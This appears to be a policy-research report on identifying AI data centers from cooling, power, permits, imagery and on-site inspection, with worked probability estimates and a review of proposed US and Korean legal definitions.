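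DataBank, a US colocation company, starts each hall with a concrete slab and keeps the main power and cooling equipment outside the hall. According to *Data center provider rolls out an agile framework for HPC-ready facilities*, the company can later add a raised floor or run water pipes to the racks, and can supply 208 or 415 volts without changing the equipment upstream. Technology Magazine (2026) reports that adding CDUs and secondary water loops can raise a hall's power density from 250 watts per square foot to 500 or more.

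At 2.5 to 3 square meters per rack, 250 watts per square foot is about 7 to 8 kW per rack. Doubling the density to 500 watts per square foot gives 13 to 16 kW per rack, which is still normal for a cloud hall. But at that density a 20,000-square-foot hall would have 10 MW, enough for 75 GB200 racks that would take up only about a tenth of the floor. A permit for this kind of upgrade is therefore consistent with either cloud or AI use.

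The original drawings of a flexible hall are weak evidence of whether it is used for AI. A capped water pipe above a row or a 415-volt supply shows only what the owner wanted to be able to install. Equipment added later is still good evidence, especially coolant distribution units (CDUs) with hoses running to the racks. The date on a drawing or purchase order helps distinguish original features from later additions.

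### Leased halls

A landlord usually knows even less than an owner about the future hardware. Data Center Frontier's *How Configurable, Modular Hybrid Cooling Solves for Hyperscale Uncertainty*, a developer's sponsored article, describes tenants who must estimate their split between liquid and air cooling months or years before they know it. A tenant might guess 70% liquid and 30% air, then ask for a hall that can handle 100% of either to be safe. Landlords commonly respond by installing two complete cooling systems, so an 8 MW hall gets 8 MW of CDUs and 8 MW of fan walls.

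Neither cooling sign is reliable in such a hall. Its air-handling capacity equals its IT power, as in a conventional hall, but so does its CDU capacity, as in a hall full of Vera Rubin racks. An analyst who checked only one of the two systems could be too confident that the hall is conventional or that it is built for AI.

The tenant's own records are more useful than the landlord's brochure. Uptime Institute notes that details of the tenant's hardware can clarify how much of the heat goes to liquid and how much to air. Permits for fitting out the hall may also show the busways and rack layout, and a lease may give the contracted power per rack. The capacity a landlord advertises can be too broad to identify a tenant's hardware. Data Center Frontier's *Hybrid Data Center Designs Offer Flexibility for Transition to Liquid Cooling* says that Aligned, a data center company, cools racks of up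 to 50 kW with air and offers an extension for up to 300 kW, a range that covers almost every rack now in production. The same article notes that landlords' liquid cooling was often a custom installation in part of a suite or hall, so one liquid-cooled tenant is little evidence of how the next room is cooled.

Outdoor equipment may also show only what the builder planned. The images used for Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* show 17 cooling units on the roof of one building while its shell is still under construction.

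### Conventional buildings converted to AI

Meta (2025) describes an unusually large conversion, in which the company emptied five working data centers and, within months, turned them into a single cluster of 129,000 H100 GPUs. In late 2023 it had built two clusters of 24,000 H100s, each designed to use all the power in a data center building. At about 1.3 kW per GPU, the larger cluster would draw roughly 168 MW, or 34 MW per building, which is consistent with Meta's statement that a building typically has power in the low tens of megawatts.

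The new servers needed no more power than the buildings already had, so the substations, generators and outdoor cooling probably needed little change. An analyst comparing satellite images from before and after the conversion from conventional to AI use might have found no difference. Opening dates would also have been misleading. The analyst could have detected the change from records of thousands of old servers leaving and new ones arriving, or by inspecting the servers and network cables inside.

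H100 servers can be cooled by air alone, but a GB200 rack needs liquid cooling. If an old hall has no water at the racks, operators can use liquid-to-air coolant distribution units, which pass the heat to the room's air. Microsoft is using these units to add AI capacity quickly in its air-cooled data centers, according to its *Accelerating open source infrastructure development for frontier AI at scale*. Amazon built its own version for GB200 racks, with a pumping unit, a water distribution cabinet and fan coils. TechRadar's *AWS is working on proprietary innovative cooling tech* reports that Amazon can install it in existing halls without redesigning the building.

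Some of these halls have no chilled water. According to DCD's *Air-assisted direct liquid cooling*, many facilities rely on outside air instead, and the unit beside Microsoft's custom rack has no pipes leading elsewhere. A building without chillers or a water loop can therefore still contain liquid-cooled accelerators.

The cooling units take up space that would otherwise hold computers, which lowers the apparent rack density. In Meta's six-rack pod, the middle two racks hold 72 Blackwell GPUs and draw about 140 kW, while the other four only cool them. Google's Brazos puts three cooling units in a cabinet next to the computing rack, according to *Introducing Brazos* (Padilla and Iyengar, 2026). Microsoft's newest unit is two floor tiles wide and can cool a rack of more than 240 kW, according to *Next Generation HXU* (andy_reg, 2025), a post on the company's infrastructure blog. The last column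 below assumes that a computing rack is one tile wide.

| Design | Power of the computing racks | Positions for computing and cooling | Average per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | about 140 kW | 2 + 4 | 23 kW |
| Google Brazos | 60 kW | 1 + 1 | 30 kW |
| Microsoft | 240 kW | 1 + 2 | 80 kW |

An analyst who counted all six of Meta's racks as computer racks would get an average of 23 kW each, which fits many kinds of hardware. Even the two GPU racks draw only about 70 kW each, because Meta splits 72 GPUs between two racks, while NVIDIA normally puts them in one. Few standard AI racks draw between 60 and 100 kW.

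The building's power supply still limits how many pods it can hold. Suppose an old hall has 1,000 rack positions at 8 kW each, or 8 MW in all. It could power 57 of Meta's pods, with about 4,100 GPUs, in 342 positions. The other 658 would have to stay empty or switched off. If a hall uses all its power on a third of its floor, that is a useful sign of conversion, and a floor plan with an electrical schedule may be enough to show it.

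Airflow is another limit. Removing 240 kW of heat takes about 17 cubic meters of air per second if the air warms by 12°C, roughly 24 times what a 10 kW rack needs. Most old halls could probably support 240 kW racks only if the racks were widely spaced. On capacity alone, though, Microsoft's unit could cool a 227 kW Vera Rubin rack, so even the newest hardware doesn't always need a new building.

These conversions remove several of the best cooling signs. They use no warm facility water, the air handlers still carry the full heat load, and the outdoor plant can stay unchanged. The remaining signs are cold plates, manifolds, hoses and purchase records for coolant. The cooling cabinets may be harder to find in an electrical schedule because Brazos runs on direct current from the rack's busbar. None of these parts proves that the chips are accelerators, because Google also offers Brazos for other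 high-performance computing.

### Campuses with both kinds of hall

On a large cloud campus, AI and conventional buildings may share a substation and an owner. Records for the whole site are then of little use for identifying which type a building is, but differences between neighboring buildings can help.

Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia has three zones, and builders began clearing land for all of them in October 2023. In *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI judges that the West and South zones have enough cooling to indicate AI use, while the North Zone does not. Its estimate of 170 MW of IT power covers three buildings in the West and South zones that were operating by August 2026. A utility record for the whole campus would also include the North Zone, so an analyst who attributed all of that power to AI would overestimate the number of chips.

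Comparing buildings works only if they are finished. In February 2025, Building 4 in the South Zone was structurally complete but still lacked several cooling towers. An analyst comparing it with its neighbors then could have mistaken it for a conventional building. Epoch AI didn't count it as operational until May 2026, when it found cars parked outside and signs that fans were moving.

Buildings with less cooling may also contain accelerators. Each megawatt of air-cooled load in a building like those in the North Zone could run about 780 H100s, or some number of Huawei's own chips. Comparing the buildings' cooling can therefore show which ones hold most of a campus's AI hardware, but it can't rule out accelerators in the rest.

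The type of chip also affects estimates of computing capacity. Epoch AI puts Horinger's three buildings at 81,000 H100-equivalents in total, or 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent, because it expects them to contain Huawei's less efficient Ascend chips. The estimate would have been more than 210,000 at the ratio for OpenAI's Abilene campus, 0.8 kW.

Some AI clusters occupy more than one building. Meta is building its 1-gigawatt Prometheus cluster across several of its traditional data centers, weatherproof tents and nearby colocation facilities. An estimate of such a cluster's size based on a single building would miss most of it. Analysts can still classify each hall separately, but a building's outline helps little with a tent, and the colocation facilities raise the problems of leased space. Epoch AI acknowledges that it sometimes doesn't know who uses a data center or how much of it they use.

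### Dividing the power between liquid and air

If a building has separate liquid and air cooling systems, their capacities can show roughly how much power goes to liquid-cooled racks. Suppose a building has 100 MW of IT power, a liquid loop that can remove 60 MW of heat and air handlers that can remove 40 MW. These figures exclude spares. If both systems are full:

liquid-cooled racks = liquid capacity / liquid share

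other equipment = air capacity − liquid-cooled racks × (1 − liquid share)

If liquid removes 85% of their heat, the liquid-cooled racks draw 60 / 0.85 = 70.6 MW. The liquid removes 60 MW, and the other 10.6 MW goes into the room. This leaves 40 − 10.6 = 29.4 MW of air cooling for everything else.

Uptime Institute says servers with cold plates typically release 15 to 30% of their heat into the air, so the liquid removes the other 70 to 85%. The table also has a row for fully liquid-cooled racks such as the Vera Rubin.

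| Liquid share | Liquid-cooled racks | Their heat in the air | Other equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 86 MW | 26 MW | 14 MW |
| 85% | 71 MW | 11 MW | 29 MW |
| 100% | 60 MW | 0 MW | 40 MW |

The same cooling plant can support more power in partly liquid-cooled racks than in fully liquid-cooled ones, because the partly liquid-cooled racks also use the air system. An analyst who doesn't know the hardware generation should keep the whole range of power estimates. Any part of the liquid loop that feeds rear doors counts as air-cooling capacity.

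AI racks need supporting equipment, much of it air-cooled, so not everything outside the liquid-cooled racks is conventional. In Schneider Electric's GB200 hall, network racks draw one sixth as much power as the AI racks. At that ratio, 71 MW of AI racks would need about 12 MW of network equipment, which leaves about 18 MW of the 29 MW unexplained.

That 18 MW could power either ordinary cloud servers or about 1,200 air-cooled DGX B300 servers with 9,700 GPUs in total. So if the liquid-cooled racks hold accelerators, AI servers use 71 to 88 of the building's 100 MW. With fully liquid-cooled racks and the same ratio of network equipment, the range is 60 to 90 MW. AI servers use most of the power in every case, but the estimate of computing capacity varies by as much as half.

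Air-cooled accelerators are common enough to make the upper end of these ranges realistic. Liu (2026), in *Data center infrastructure is rapidly evolving to meet AI workload demands*, reports on a survey of 985 IT decision-makers in which 44% of those managing AI workloads used air cooling. Of those with direct-to-chip systems, 90% also used air cooling. These percentages may be unreliable, because the same survey found that 49% used two-phase immersion, in which the fluid boils off the chips, while only 22% of respondents in Uptime Institute's 2025 survey used any direct liquid cooling. Still, the 44% figure would have to be a large overestimate before an analyst could assume that air-cooled equipment is conventional.

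The calculation also assumes that the two cooling capacities add up to the IT power. They don't in a leased hall with two complete systems. If the IT power is known, for example from the UPS schedule, the liquid-cooled racks must fall between two limits:

lowest = (IT power − air capacity) / liquid share

highest = liquid capacity / liquid share, or the IT power if that is smaller

The lower limit is zero if the air system could handle the entire load. The next table uses the same cooling plant and 85% liquid share but changes the IT power.

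| IT power | Liquid-cooled racks | Share of IT power |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 71 MW | 71% |
| 80 MW | 47 to 71 MW | 59 to 88% |
| 60 MW | 24 to 60 MW | 39 to 100% |

With 60 MW of IT power, the cooling plant's capacity is no longer enough to show that liquid-cooled racks use most of the power. The landlord's hall has 8 MW of each cooling system and 8 MW of IT power, so liquid-cooled racks could use anywhere from zero to 8 MW, and the split can't be inferred from the installed capacities.

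Measurements can narrow the range. If heat meters show that the liquid loop is carrying 30 MW, and liquid removes 85% of the heat from the racks on it, those racks are drawing about 35 MW, regardless of how much capacity the owner installed. A single reading doesn't show how much equipment is idle.

### Small sites and factory-built modules

Everything so far assumes that someone has already found the building and knows it is a data center. For small sites, this is harder than telling whether the data center is used for AI. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how the evidence visible outdoors decreases as a site gets smaller, assuming about 1 kW per H100-equivalent. The figures for other buildings come from a US government survey of commercial buildings.

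| Site size | Power | Outdoor cooling | How common it is elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant | Towers at 43% of buildings above 18,500 square meters, but 3% of smaller ones |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers at 3% of buildings, with 19% of floor space |
| 100 H100-equivalents | 100 kW | Small condensers beside a container | Packaged air conditioners at 43% of buildings |

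A 10 MW data center fits in about 2,000 square meters, and a row of cooling towers is unusual beside a building that small. About 3% of small buildings have towers, compared with 43% of large ones. The likelihood ratio for a data center is therefore at most about 33 (1 / 0.03) among small buildings and 2.3 (1 / 0.43) among large ones, and it reaches those limits only if every data center has towers. Both ratios are for data centers of any kind, AI or conventional.

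A site of this size could also use air-cooled chillers, as OpenAI's far larger Abilene campus does, with 24 fans on each. A 10 MW site would need about eight 1.5 MW chillers, plus spares. Eight large chillers beside a 2,000-square-meter building would also be unusual, so the amount of cooling relative to floor area is a better sign than the type of cooling equipment. A 1 MW site needs only one chiller and perhaps a spare, which would be unremarkable at a hotel or supermarket.

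Many of the smallest sites are factory-built modules. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Vertiv and Schneider Electric designs of about 1 MW that use air-cooled chillers and no cooling towers. Vertiv's smaller SmartMod fits in a 12-meter container and has two to six refrigerant cooling units between its racks. The cooling units' outdoor condensers look like those of any commercial air conditioner of the same capacity.

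A module has no distinctive outdoor plant, but it is a catalog product, so its model number can lead to a data sheet with its rated power and cooling. These ratings can exclude some hardware. For example, a container limited to 100 kW can't run a GB200 rack at full load, though it could run nine DGX H100 servers with 72 GPUs. Delivery records and the electrical connection can help exclude hardware too. A site with ten 1 MW modules may be easier to recognize than a site with one, because the modules stand in a row with their chillers. Grid batteries and cryptocurrency mines also come in rows of containers, so an analyst would have to rule them out.

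Newer chips fit the same amount of computing into less space. By the 16-bit comparison, one Vera Rubin rack provides about 288 H100-equivalents at 227 kW. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents could consist of four racks, and one with 10,000 would take about 35 racks and 8 MW, before counting supporting equipment. That is only about a fifth less power than Koopmanschap and Barten's figure, so the larger site would still need nearly as much cooling. It could fit in a much smaller building, where the cooling would be more conspicuous.

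Lowering the power threshold also quickly increases the number of candidate buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Most of these would be conventional. A 100 kW data center uses about as much electricity as a medium-sized business with refrigeration or round-the-clock operations, and the United States has millions of such businesses.

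Epoch AI lists data centers below 100 MW as a gap in its coverage and says that together they could provide a significant amount of AI computing.

### How well an image classifier finds small sites

The best direct test of this pattern is Joshua Clymer's satellite-image classifier, which found every site above 10 MW and missed the four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten base their 10 MW threshold on its results. Three of the four missed sites had capacities of 1.2 MW or less, and Clymer's notes describe the smallest as a university cluster.

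The result fits the cooling evidence, but it rests on only four misses. A classifier that could find half of all small sites would still miss four in a row one time in 16, and a true detection rate of up to about 53% is compatible with the result at the 95% confidence level. The perfect score above 10 MW has a similar limitation. For example, a classifier that misses one large site in seven would still find every site in a sample of 20 about 5% of the time.

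The largest site the classifier missed was 3.2 MW, and the sample included none between that size and 10 MW, so the test can't show whether detection becomes unreliable at 4 MW or at 9 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold rests on this single analysis, which shows that detection is possible at 10 MW but doesn't establish the smallest detectable site.

False alarms matter as much as misses in a wide search. A classifier that wrongly flags one ordinary building in 1,000 would produce about 1,000 false alarms in a search of a million buildings, which is comparable to the number of data centers above 10 MW in the world. Someone would have to check each flagged building by other means. Clymer's classifier is meant to detect data centers of any kind, so its correct detections would include conventional ones.

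Electricity records are a good second check because they don't depend on how a building looks. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, while a data center's load stays nearly flat. A 500-square-meter building with one ordinary chiller would attract little attention in an image, but a steady load of 1 MW would come to 2 kW per square meter. However, cold stores and telephone exchanges can also have flat loads, and an analyst needs the utility's cooperation to see the records.

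## Combining the signs into a judgement

Permits, images and drawings usually give an analyst several signs but no decisive one. The five steps below combine these signs into a judgement that others can check.

1. Confirm that the site is a data center. The usual evidence is cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation together, supported by a flat electricity load. This step comes first because the likelihood ratios for AI compare AI halls with other data halls. They don't apply to a brewery, which may also have chilled water and a heavy electrical supply. If an analyst is 70% sure that a site is a data center, and 82% sure that it is an AI hall if so, the overall probability is 0.70 × 0.82, or 57%.

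2. Bound the power of each building. For every source, note whether it gives IT or facility power, and whether the equipment is planned or installed. Epoch AI values permits for planned capacity and images for installed capacity, and it trusts estimates from known chip numbers more than estimates from cooling equipment. Meter readings need a correction, because Epoch AI puts average consumption at 60 to 80% of capacity. A site that averages 60 MW over a year therefore probably has a capacity of 75 to 100 MW. If two sources differ by more than their errors allow, look for a misidentified machine or an uncounted spare before averaging them.

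3. Classify each hall separately. Start with what the evidence rules out. For example, a hall that can't deliver more than 10 kW to any rack can't run a 72-GPU rack. If the hall is mixed, estimate the AI share of its power as a range. List the other explanations that remain possible, such as a supercomputer without accelerators.

4. Assign a confidence level, using the odds rule and the scale below. Keep this separate from the uncertainty about power, because an analyst can know a hall's power well and its contents hardly at all.

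5. Name the record or visit most likely to change the answer.

### Working the odds

If, as an illustration, 90% of AI halls and 5% of other halls have liquid cooling, then finding it gives a likelihood ratio of 18. A prior probability of 20% that a hall is used for AI means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying by 18 gives odds of 4.5, which is a probability of 4.5 / 5.5, or 82%. With a prior of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, the same evidence raises the probability to only 49%.

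The second result is so low because other halls far outnumber AI halls. If 100 of 2,000 halls (5%) are AI halls, 90 of those have liquid cooling, but so do 95 of the other 1,900. A liquid-cooled hall picked at random therefore has a 90 in 185 chance of being an AI hall.

The next table adds a higher prior and two new situations. In the first, liquid cooling has spread to 30% of non-AI halls, which cuts the ratio to 3. In the second, the analyst has checked for liquid cooling and found none.

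| Prior | Liquid cooling found, 5% of other halls have it | Liquid cooling found, 30% of other halls have it | No liquid cooling, 5% of other halls have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49% | 14% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 82% | 43% | 3% |
| 50% | 95% | 75% | 10% |

The prior should come from facts that the analyst won't use again later. If the 20% already reflects a lease by an AI company, the lease can't count again as evidence. If the analyst has no good basis for choosing one prior, it is better to do the calculation with two and report both results.

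Mistakes in reading the evidence also lower the ratio. Suppose an analyst always recognizes direct-to-chip cooling on a drawing, but also mistakenly reports it in 10% of the halls that lack it, perhaps by confusing it with rear doors. The analyst will then report it in 91% of AI halls (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10) and 14.5% of others (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10). The ratio drops from 18 to about 6, and a 20% prior rises to 61% instead of 82%. Checking where the hoses go may therefore help more than looking for another sign.

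### Signs with a common cause

Multiplying the likelihood ratios for dense racks, liquid cooling and heavy busways overstates the evidence, because these signs often appear together. If each had a ratio of 18, the product would be 5,832, which would raise a 5% prior to 99.7%, far too high.

Multiplication works only if finding one sign doesn't make the others more likely among either AI halls or other halls. Here all three signs follow from the choice of rack power. A designer who chooses 130 kW racks needs liquid cooling and busways that can carry the current, whatever chips the racks hold. A supercomputer without accelerators, such as LineShine, would show all three signs, so checking the second and third would not correct a mistaken judgement based on the first.

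The correct calculation counts only what a new sign adds among halls that already have the earlier one:

combined ratio = ratio of first sign × (share of AI halls with the first sign that also have the second / same share for other halls)

Suppose 88 of the 90 liquid-cooled AI halls and 86 of the 95 other liquid-cooled halls also have racks too dense for air cooling. Finding such racks in a liquid-cooled hall then raises the probability that it is an AI hall from 49% to 51%. If all the halls with these racks also have heavy busways, because the racks need the current, finding the busways leaves the probability at 51%.

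An exact rack density can still help if it excludes an explanation that liquid cooling left open. For example, a rack of liquid-cooled general-purpose servers might draw 64 kW, so a measurement of 130 kW rules out such servers but not a supercomputer.

Evidence with a different cause is usually more useful. Suppose that among liquid-cooled halls, 95% of AI halls and 40% of others have a fast network connection to every server (these figures are also invented). The others would include supercomputers, which need such networks, and cryptocurrency mines, which don't. Starting from 49%, purchase records that show the network would raise the probability to 69%, and records that show only ordinary cables would lower it to 7%. The busway drawing could barely change the probability, so the purchase records are the better choice for an analyst with time to request only one document.

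The best next step depends on which explanation is still open:

| Explanation still open | Record or visit that would test it |
|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency mine | Purchase records for fast switches and optical cables |
| Supercomputer without accelerators | The owner's description of the machine, or a look inside a server |
| Liquid-cooled general-purpose servers | CDU schedule and rack drawing, to calculate the power per server |
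| Landlord's hall awaiting tenants | Lease, fit-out permits and a meter reading |
| AI servers spread thinly among ordinary-looking racks | Circuit schedule, or a visit to look at the servers and cables |

### The Stargate campus in Abilene

OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which companies have discussed openly, shows what physical evidence can establish. Oracle owns the chips, OpenAI uses them, and Crusoe developed the eight buildings.

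Epoch AI's six estimates of each building's facility power ranged from 139 to 190 MW and came partly from direct reports and partly from its cooling and chip models. It settled on 147 MW, well below the midpoint of 165 MW, because it compared the sources instead of averaging them.

The substations give a rough check on the figure of 147 MW per building at full load. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists one of 200 MW and another of 1 GW, which together come to 150 MW for each of the eight buildings. Epoch AI describes the smaller one as enough for the first two buildings, but they would need 294 MW at full load. Either its expansion in 2024 took it well past 200 MW, or the gas turbines on the site had to supply the rest. Oracle said in April 2026 that 200 MW was operational, probably meaning the two buildings' IT power of 103 MW each.

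| Question | Imagery, cooling and power equipment | Company statements and chip data |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a data center? | Yes: chillers, substations and on-site generation | Yes |
| How large is each building? | Supports estimates of roughly 139 to 190 MW of facility power | 103 MW of IT power |
| When did Building 1 start? | Looked finished on September 26, 2025, with many cars neatly parked | Crusoe announced on September 30 that the first phase was live |
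| Which chips does it use? | No specific evidence | NVIDIA GB200 racks, with deliveries from June 2025 |
| Who owns and uses the chips? | No evidence | Oracle and OpenAI |

The AI label for Abilene came from the companies. Conventional data centers also use air-cooled chillers, and the smaller substation dates from 2022, two years before crews began clearing land for Building 1. An analyst with only the images could have concluded that Abilene was a very large data center, probably built for AI given its size and date, but couldn't have identified the GB200 chips.

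Physical evidence was still useful for checking what the companies said. Crusoe's first phase consisted of Buildings 1 and 2, so its announcement could suggest that both were running. The September image showed trucks and construction equipment at Building 2, and Epoch AI counted only Building 1 until late December. The next spring, Epoch AI used a company figure to check the physical evidence. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete on March 24, 2026, but Oracle's April figure covered only two buildings, so Epoch AI counted Buildings 3 and 4 from May.

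Power can also resolve an ambiguity in a chip count. Epoch AI expected Building 1 to hold 50,000 GB200s. A GB200 is strictly a module with two GPUs, but Epoch AI finds that such figures usually count individual GPUs. At 72 GPUs per rack, 50,000 GPUs fill about 694 racks. At 132 kW per rack, plus 14% for network and management equipment, those racks need 104 MW, close to the building's 103 MW. If the figure counted modules, the building would need about twice the power it has.

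Agreement between companies' power figures is weaker evidence than it looks. In September 2026, Oracle said it had delivered six buildings with 618 MW, six times the 103 MW that Crusoe had reported for each. The two companies were probably quoting the same design figure. Oracle's statement is good evidence that the buildings were ready, but it doesn't independently confirm their power.

It is less certain when the last two buildings began operating. Oracle gave no date for them, and Epoch AI estimated a start around November 1 because Building 3 had taken about seven months to begin operating from a similar stage. A quarter of the campus's 824 MW therefore rests on an assumption about the pace of construction. There is little reason, however, to doubt that the two buildings will hold accelerators.

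### What a wrong label does to a chip estimate

Epoch AI estimates that a data center full of GB200 racks needs 2.44 watts at peak for every watt its GPUs draw. This factor multiplies the overheads for the rest of the server (1.53), for other IT equipment (1.14) and for cooling and other building loads (1.4). Each GPU draws about 1.2 kW, so for an AI building:

number of GPUs = facility power / (1.2 kW × 2.44)

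At 147 MW, the estimate is about 50,000 GPUs. Using 190 MW, the highest of the six figures, gives 65,000, an error of about 15,000. A power estimate that is too high by a factor of 1.4 would add 20,000. The error is larger, about 50,000, if the building actually holds web servers, because the true number of GPUs is then close to zero.

To estimate the total number of GPUs across many sites, an analyst can multiply the number each building would hold if it were an AI building by the probability that it is one, then add the results. A building like this one, with a 49% probability, adds about 25,000 GPUs to the total, but the building itself has either about 50,000 or few to none. A report on a single site should therefore give both possibilities and their probabilities.

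### A scale from "consistent with" to "established"

A percentage may not show what type of evidence supports it, so the scale below sets a minimum for both the probability and the type of evidence. The probabilities are proposed cutoffs. If the evidence meets only one of the two minimums, an analyst should use the lower level.

| Level | Probability | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent with an AI hall | Any, if nothing rules it out | A data center with enough power and cooling for accelerators |
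| Probably an AI hall | Above 50% | A specific sign in the hall, such as direct-to-chip cooling or rows of racks above 100 kW, and a stated prior |
| Strongly supported | Above 90% | Evidence with a different cause, such as chip purchase records or a specific statement by the owner, and no serious alternative explanation |
| Established | Above 99% | Accelerators identified on site in racks that use most of the hall's power |

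Rack density, cooling and busways can't raise a judgement above "probably", even together, because some facilities that aren't AI data centers have all three. One of Amazon's standard buildings, seen only from above, can be judged "consistent with" an AI hall. The AI label for Abilene is "strongly supported" because several companies have described the hardware and the physical evidence fits. That is enough for a research database, but a treaty inspector would want to see the chips.

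The same scale also applies when concluding that a hall is conventional. Racks of 10 kW don't prove that it is, because each could hold a DGX H100 server, so the top level again requires someone to look inside the servers.

### What an on-site check has to do

Treaty designers generally expect to need inspectors. Of the eight proposals for verifying AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include on-site inspectors and six include challenge inspections, in which inspectors can demand access to a suspicious site. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and open sources only as supplements to stronger methods, which include sensors attached to chips, staff interviews and whistleblower programs. The methods that rely on people need the least new technology. A technician could tell an interviewer what kind of servers a hall contains even if the inspector can't enter it.

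An inspector inside the hall can check a random sample of racks instead of opening every server. Because the definition of an AI hall depends on power, each rack's chance of being chosen should be proportional to its metered load. Some chosen racks will hold network equipment even in a pure AI hall. If 16 of 20 hold AI servers, the hall almost certainly qualifies, because a hall with exactly half its power in AI racks would produce 16 or more only about 0.6% of the time. The inspector should draw the sample on the day of the visit so that the operator can't prepare the chosen racks.

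Finding a small number of hidden accelerators requires a larger sample. If AI racks use 10% of a hall's power, a sample of 20 racks would miss all of them 12% of the time, and a sample of 29 would miss them less than 5% of the time. The hall would still be conventional by definition, but 10% of a 100 MW hall's power could run about 7,800 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten list one proposed agreement that would monitor anything above 16 H100s. That many fit in two servers, which together draw about 20 kW, and no realistic sample of racks would reliably find them.

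An operator may also refuse entry. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could presume a violation when this happens, as nuclear agreements do, or make refusal itself a violation. Either is a sensible legal rule, but refusal is weaker evidence of what the hall contains, since a bank or a military agency might also refuse. The analyst should record the refusal without raising the hall's level on the scale.

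### Legal definitions based on density or cooling

At least one US proposal defines an AI data center partly by rack density and cooling, but it isn't law. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in March 2026. It would halt construction and upgrades of AI data centers until Congress passes laws on AI safety, jobs and the effects of data centers. A site would count as an AI data center if it is used to develop or operate AI models "at scale". It would also count if it has more than 20 MW of power and is designed or equipped either to deliver at least 20 kW to a single rack, or to cool components with circulating liquid or by immersion.

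The U.S. House bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), uses the same definition. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced it on June 24, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). In March, an Associated Press report published by PBS, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), described the proposal as unlikely to advance in either chamber.

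The physical test gives the wrong answer in several known kinds of case:

| Facility | Holds mostly accelerators? | Meets the physical test? |
|---|---|---|
| A 42 MW supercomputer like LineShine | No | Yes |
| A 100 MW bitcoin mine with immersion cooling | No | Yes |
| A 30 MW cloud data center with one 20 kW rack | No | Yes |
| A 30 MW site with one DGX H100 server per rack | Yes | No, if no rack can receive 20 kW |
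| A 15 MW site full of Vera Rubin racks | Yes | No |

The test is especially broad because "a single server rack" is enough to meet it. About a quarter of the facilities in Uptime Institute's 2026 survey had at least one rack of 30 kW or more, though few had typical racks that dense, and the bill's threshold is below 30 kW. The test would be a poor way to identify AI data centers, but the bill's sponsors may not mind including conventional ones, since its official title calls for a moratorium on "new data centers".

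The 20 MW minimum also excludes sites with a lot of computing power. If peak PUE is 1.2 and other IT equipment draws 14% as much power as the servers, a site just under the limit could run about 64 Vera Rubin racks, equivalent to about 18,000 H100s. The definition's AI-use clause could still cover this site and the thinly spread H100s, but officials would first have to find out what the computers were doing. The bill would let the Secretary of Energy verify information through subpoenas and inspections, and these powers would help more than a stricter density threshold. A 100 kW threshold, for example, would exclude most cloud halls, but it would also miss air-cooled B300 servers and still include LineShine.

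Other American proposals mostly define AI data centers by hardware or use. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Data Center Site Selection Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) covers "high-density clusters" of accelerators, without giving a kilowatt figure in that clause. It also covers facilities that need power, cooling or water for AI work, and those whose owners advertise AI computing. A July bill from the U.S. Senate (2026) requires at least one GPU and at least 20% AI use. Taken literally, that would exclude a hall with only Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, but could include a mostly conventional building with some GPUs. The quoted wording of the bill's main definition also doesn't specify whether the 20% refers to floor area, power or computing time.

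Some texts set a physical threshold for data centers of every kind. The U.S. Senate's *Protecting Communities from Data Center Impacts discussion draft* uses an energy demand of more than 50 MW. California reporting legislation in Caltech's *Annotated state legislation on data center reporting* uses more than 10 kW of IT load and 20 watts per square foot. At 2.5 to 3 square meters per rack, the density figure equals about 0.5 to 0.6 kW per rack, so it separates computer rooms from offices but does not distinguish AI data centers from conventional ones.

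China's CECS design standard for AI computing centers, *智能计算中心设计标准* (2025), has separate sections for air-cooled and liquid-cooled servers, and for buildings and factory-made modules. Designers there evidently don't consider liquid cooling necessary for an AI site.

South Korea has gone furthest toward a working definition. Its AI data center act takes effect in March 2027, as reported by 한 (2026) in *AI 데이터센터 특별법 하위법령 윤곽…시설 인정 기준은 '전력'*, and leaves the equipment and size standards to a decree, according to the law firm Shin & Kim. A September draft let a site qualify by either its absolute power or the share of its power used by AI equipment, according to 최 (2026) in *AIDC 가르는 '기술기준' 나왔다*. The share test is close to this report's definition of an AI hall, and it would correctly exclude a bitcoin mine and include air-cooled H100s. But if the absolute power test counts all equipment, a large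 conventional site would also qualify.

Calculating a power share also requires a list of what counts as AI equipment. 한 (2026) reports in *모듈형·NPU도 고려해야"…정부, AIDC 특별법 세부기준 다듬는다* that participants at a public hearing asked how the rules would treat modular data centers and Korean-made neural processing units (NPUs), another type of accelerator.

The Korean law gives owners a reason to claim the AI label, whereas the American moratorium would give them a reason to avoid it, because declaring a hall to be for AI would stop its construction. *비수도권 50MW 이하 AIDC 전력평가 면제...지원 기준 구체화* (박, 2026) reports that the government plans to exempt AI data centers of up to 50 MW outside the Seoul region from a grid impact assessment. The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Prepare Subordinate Statutes for AI Data Center Special Act* reports that exemptions also cover conventional data centers converted to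 AI, whose exteriors might not change. An owner's statement that a hall is for AI is therefore weaker evidence in a Korean application than it would be under a moratorium. Korean officials would do better to ask for the server purchase records and the electrical schedule, and to check a sample of racks once the hall is running.
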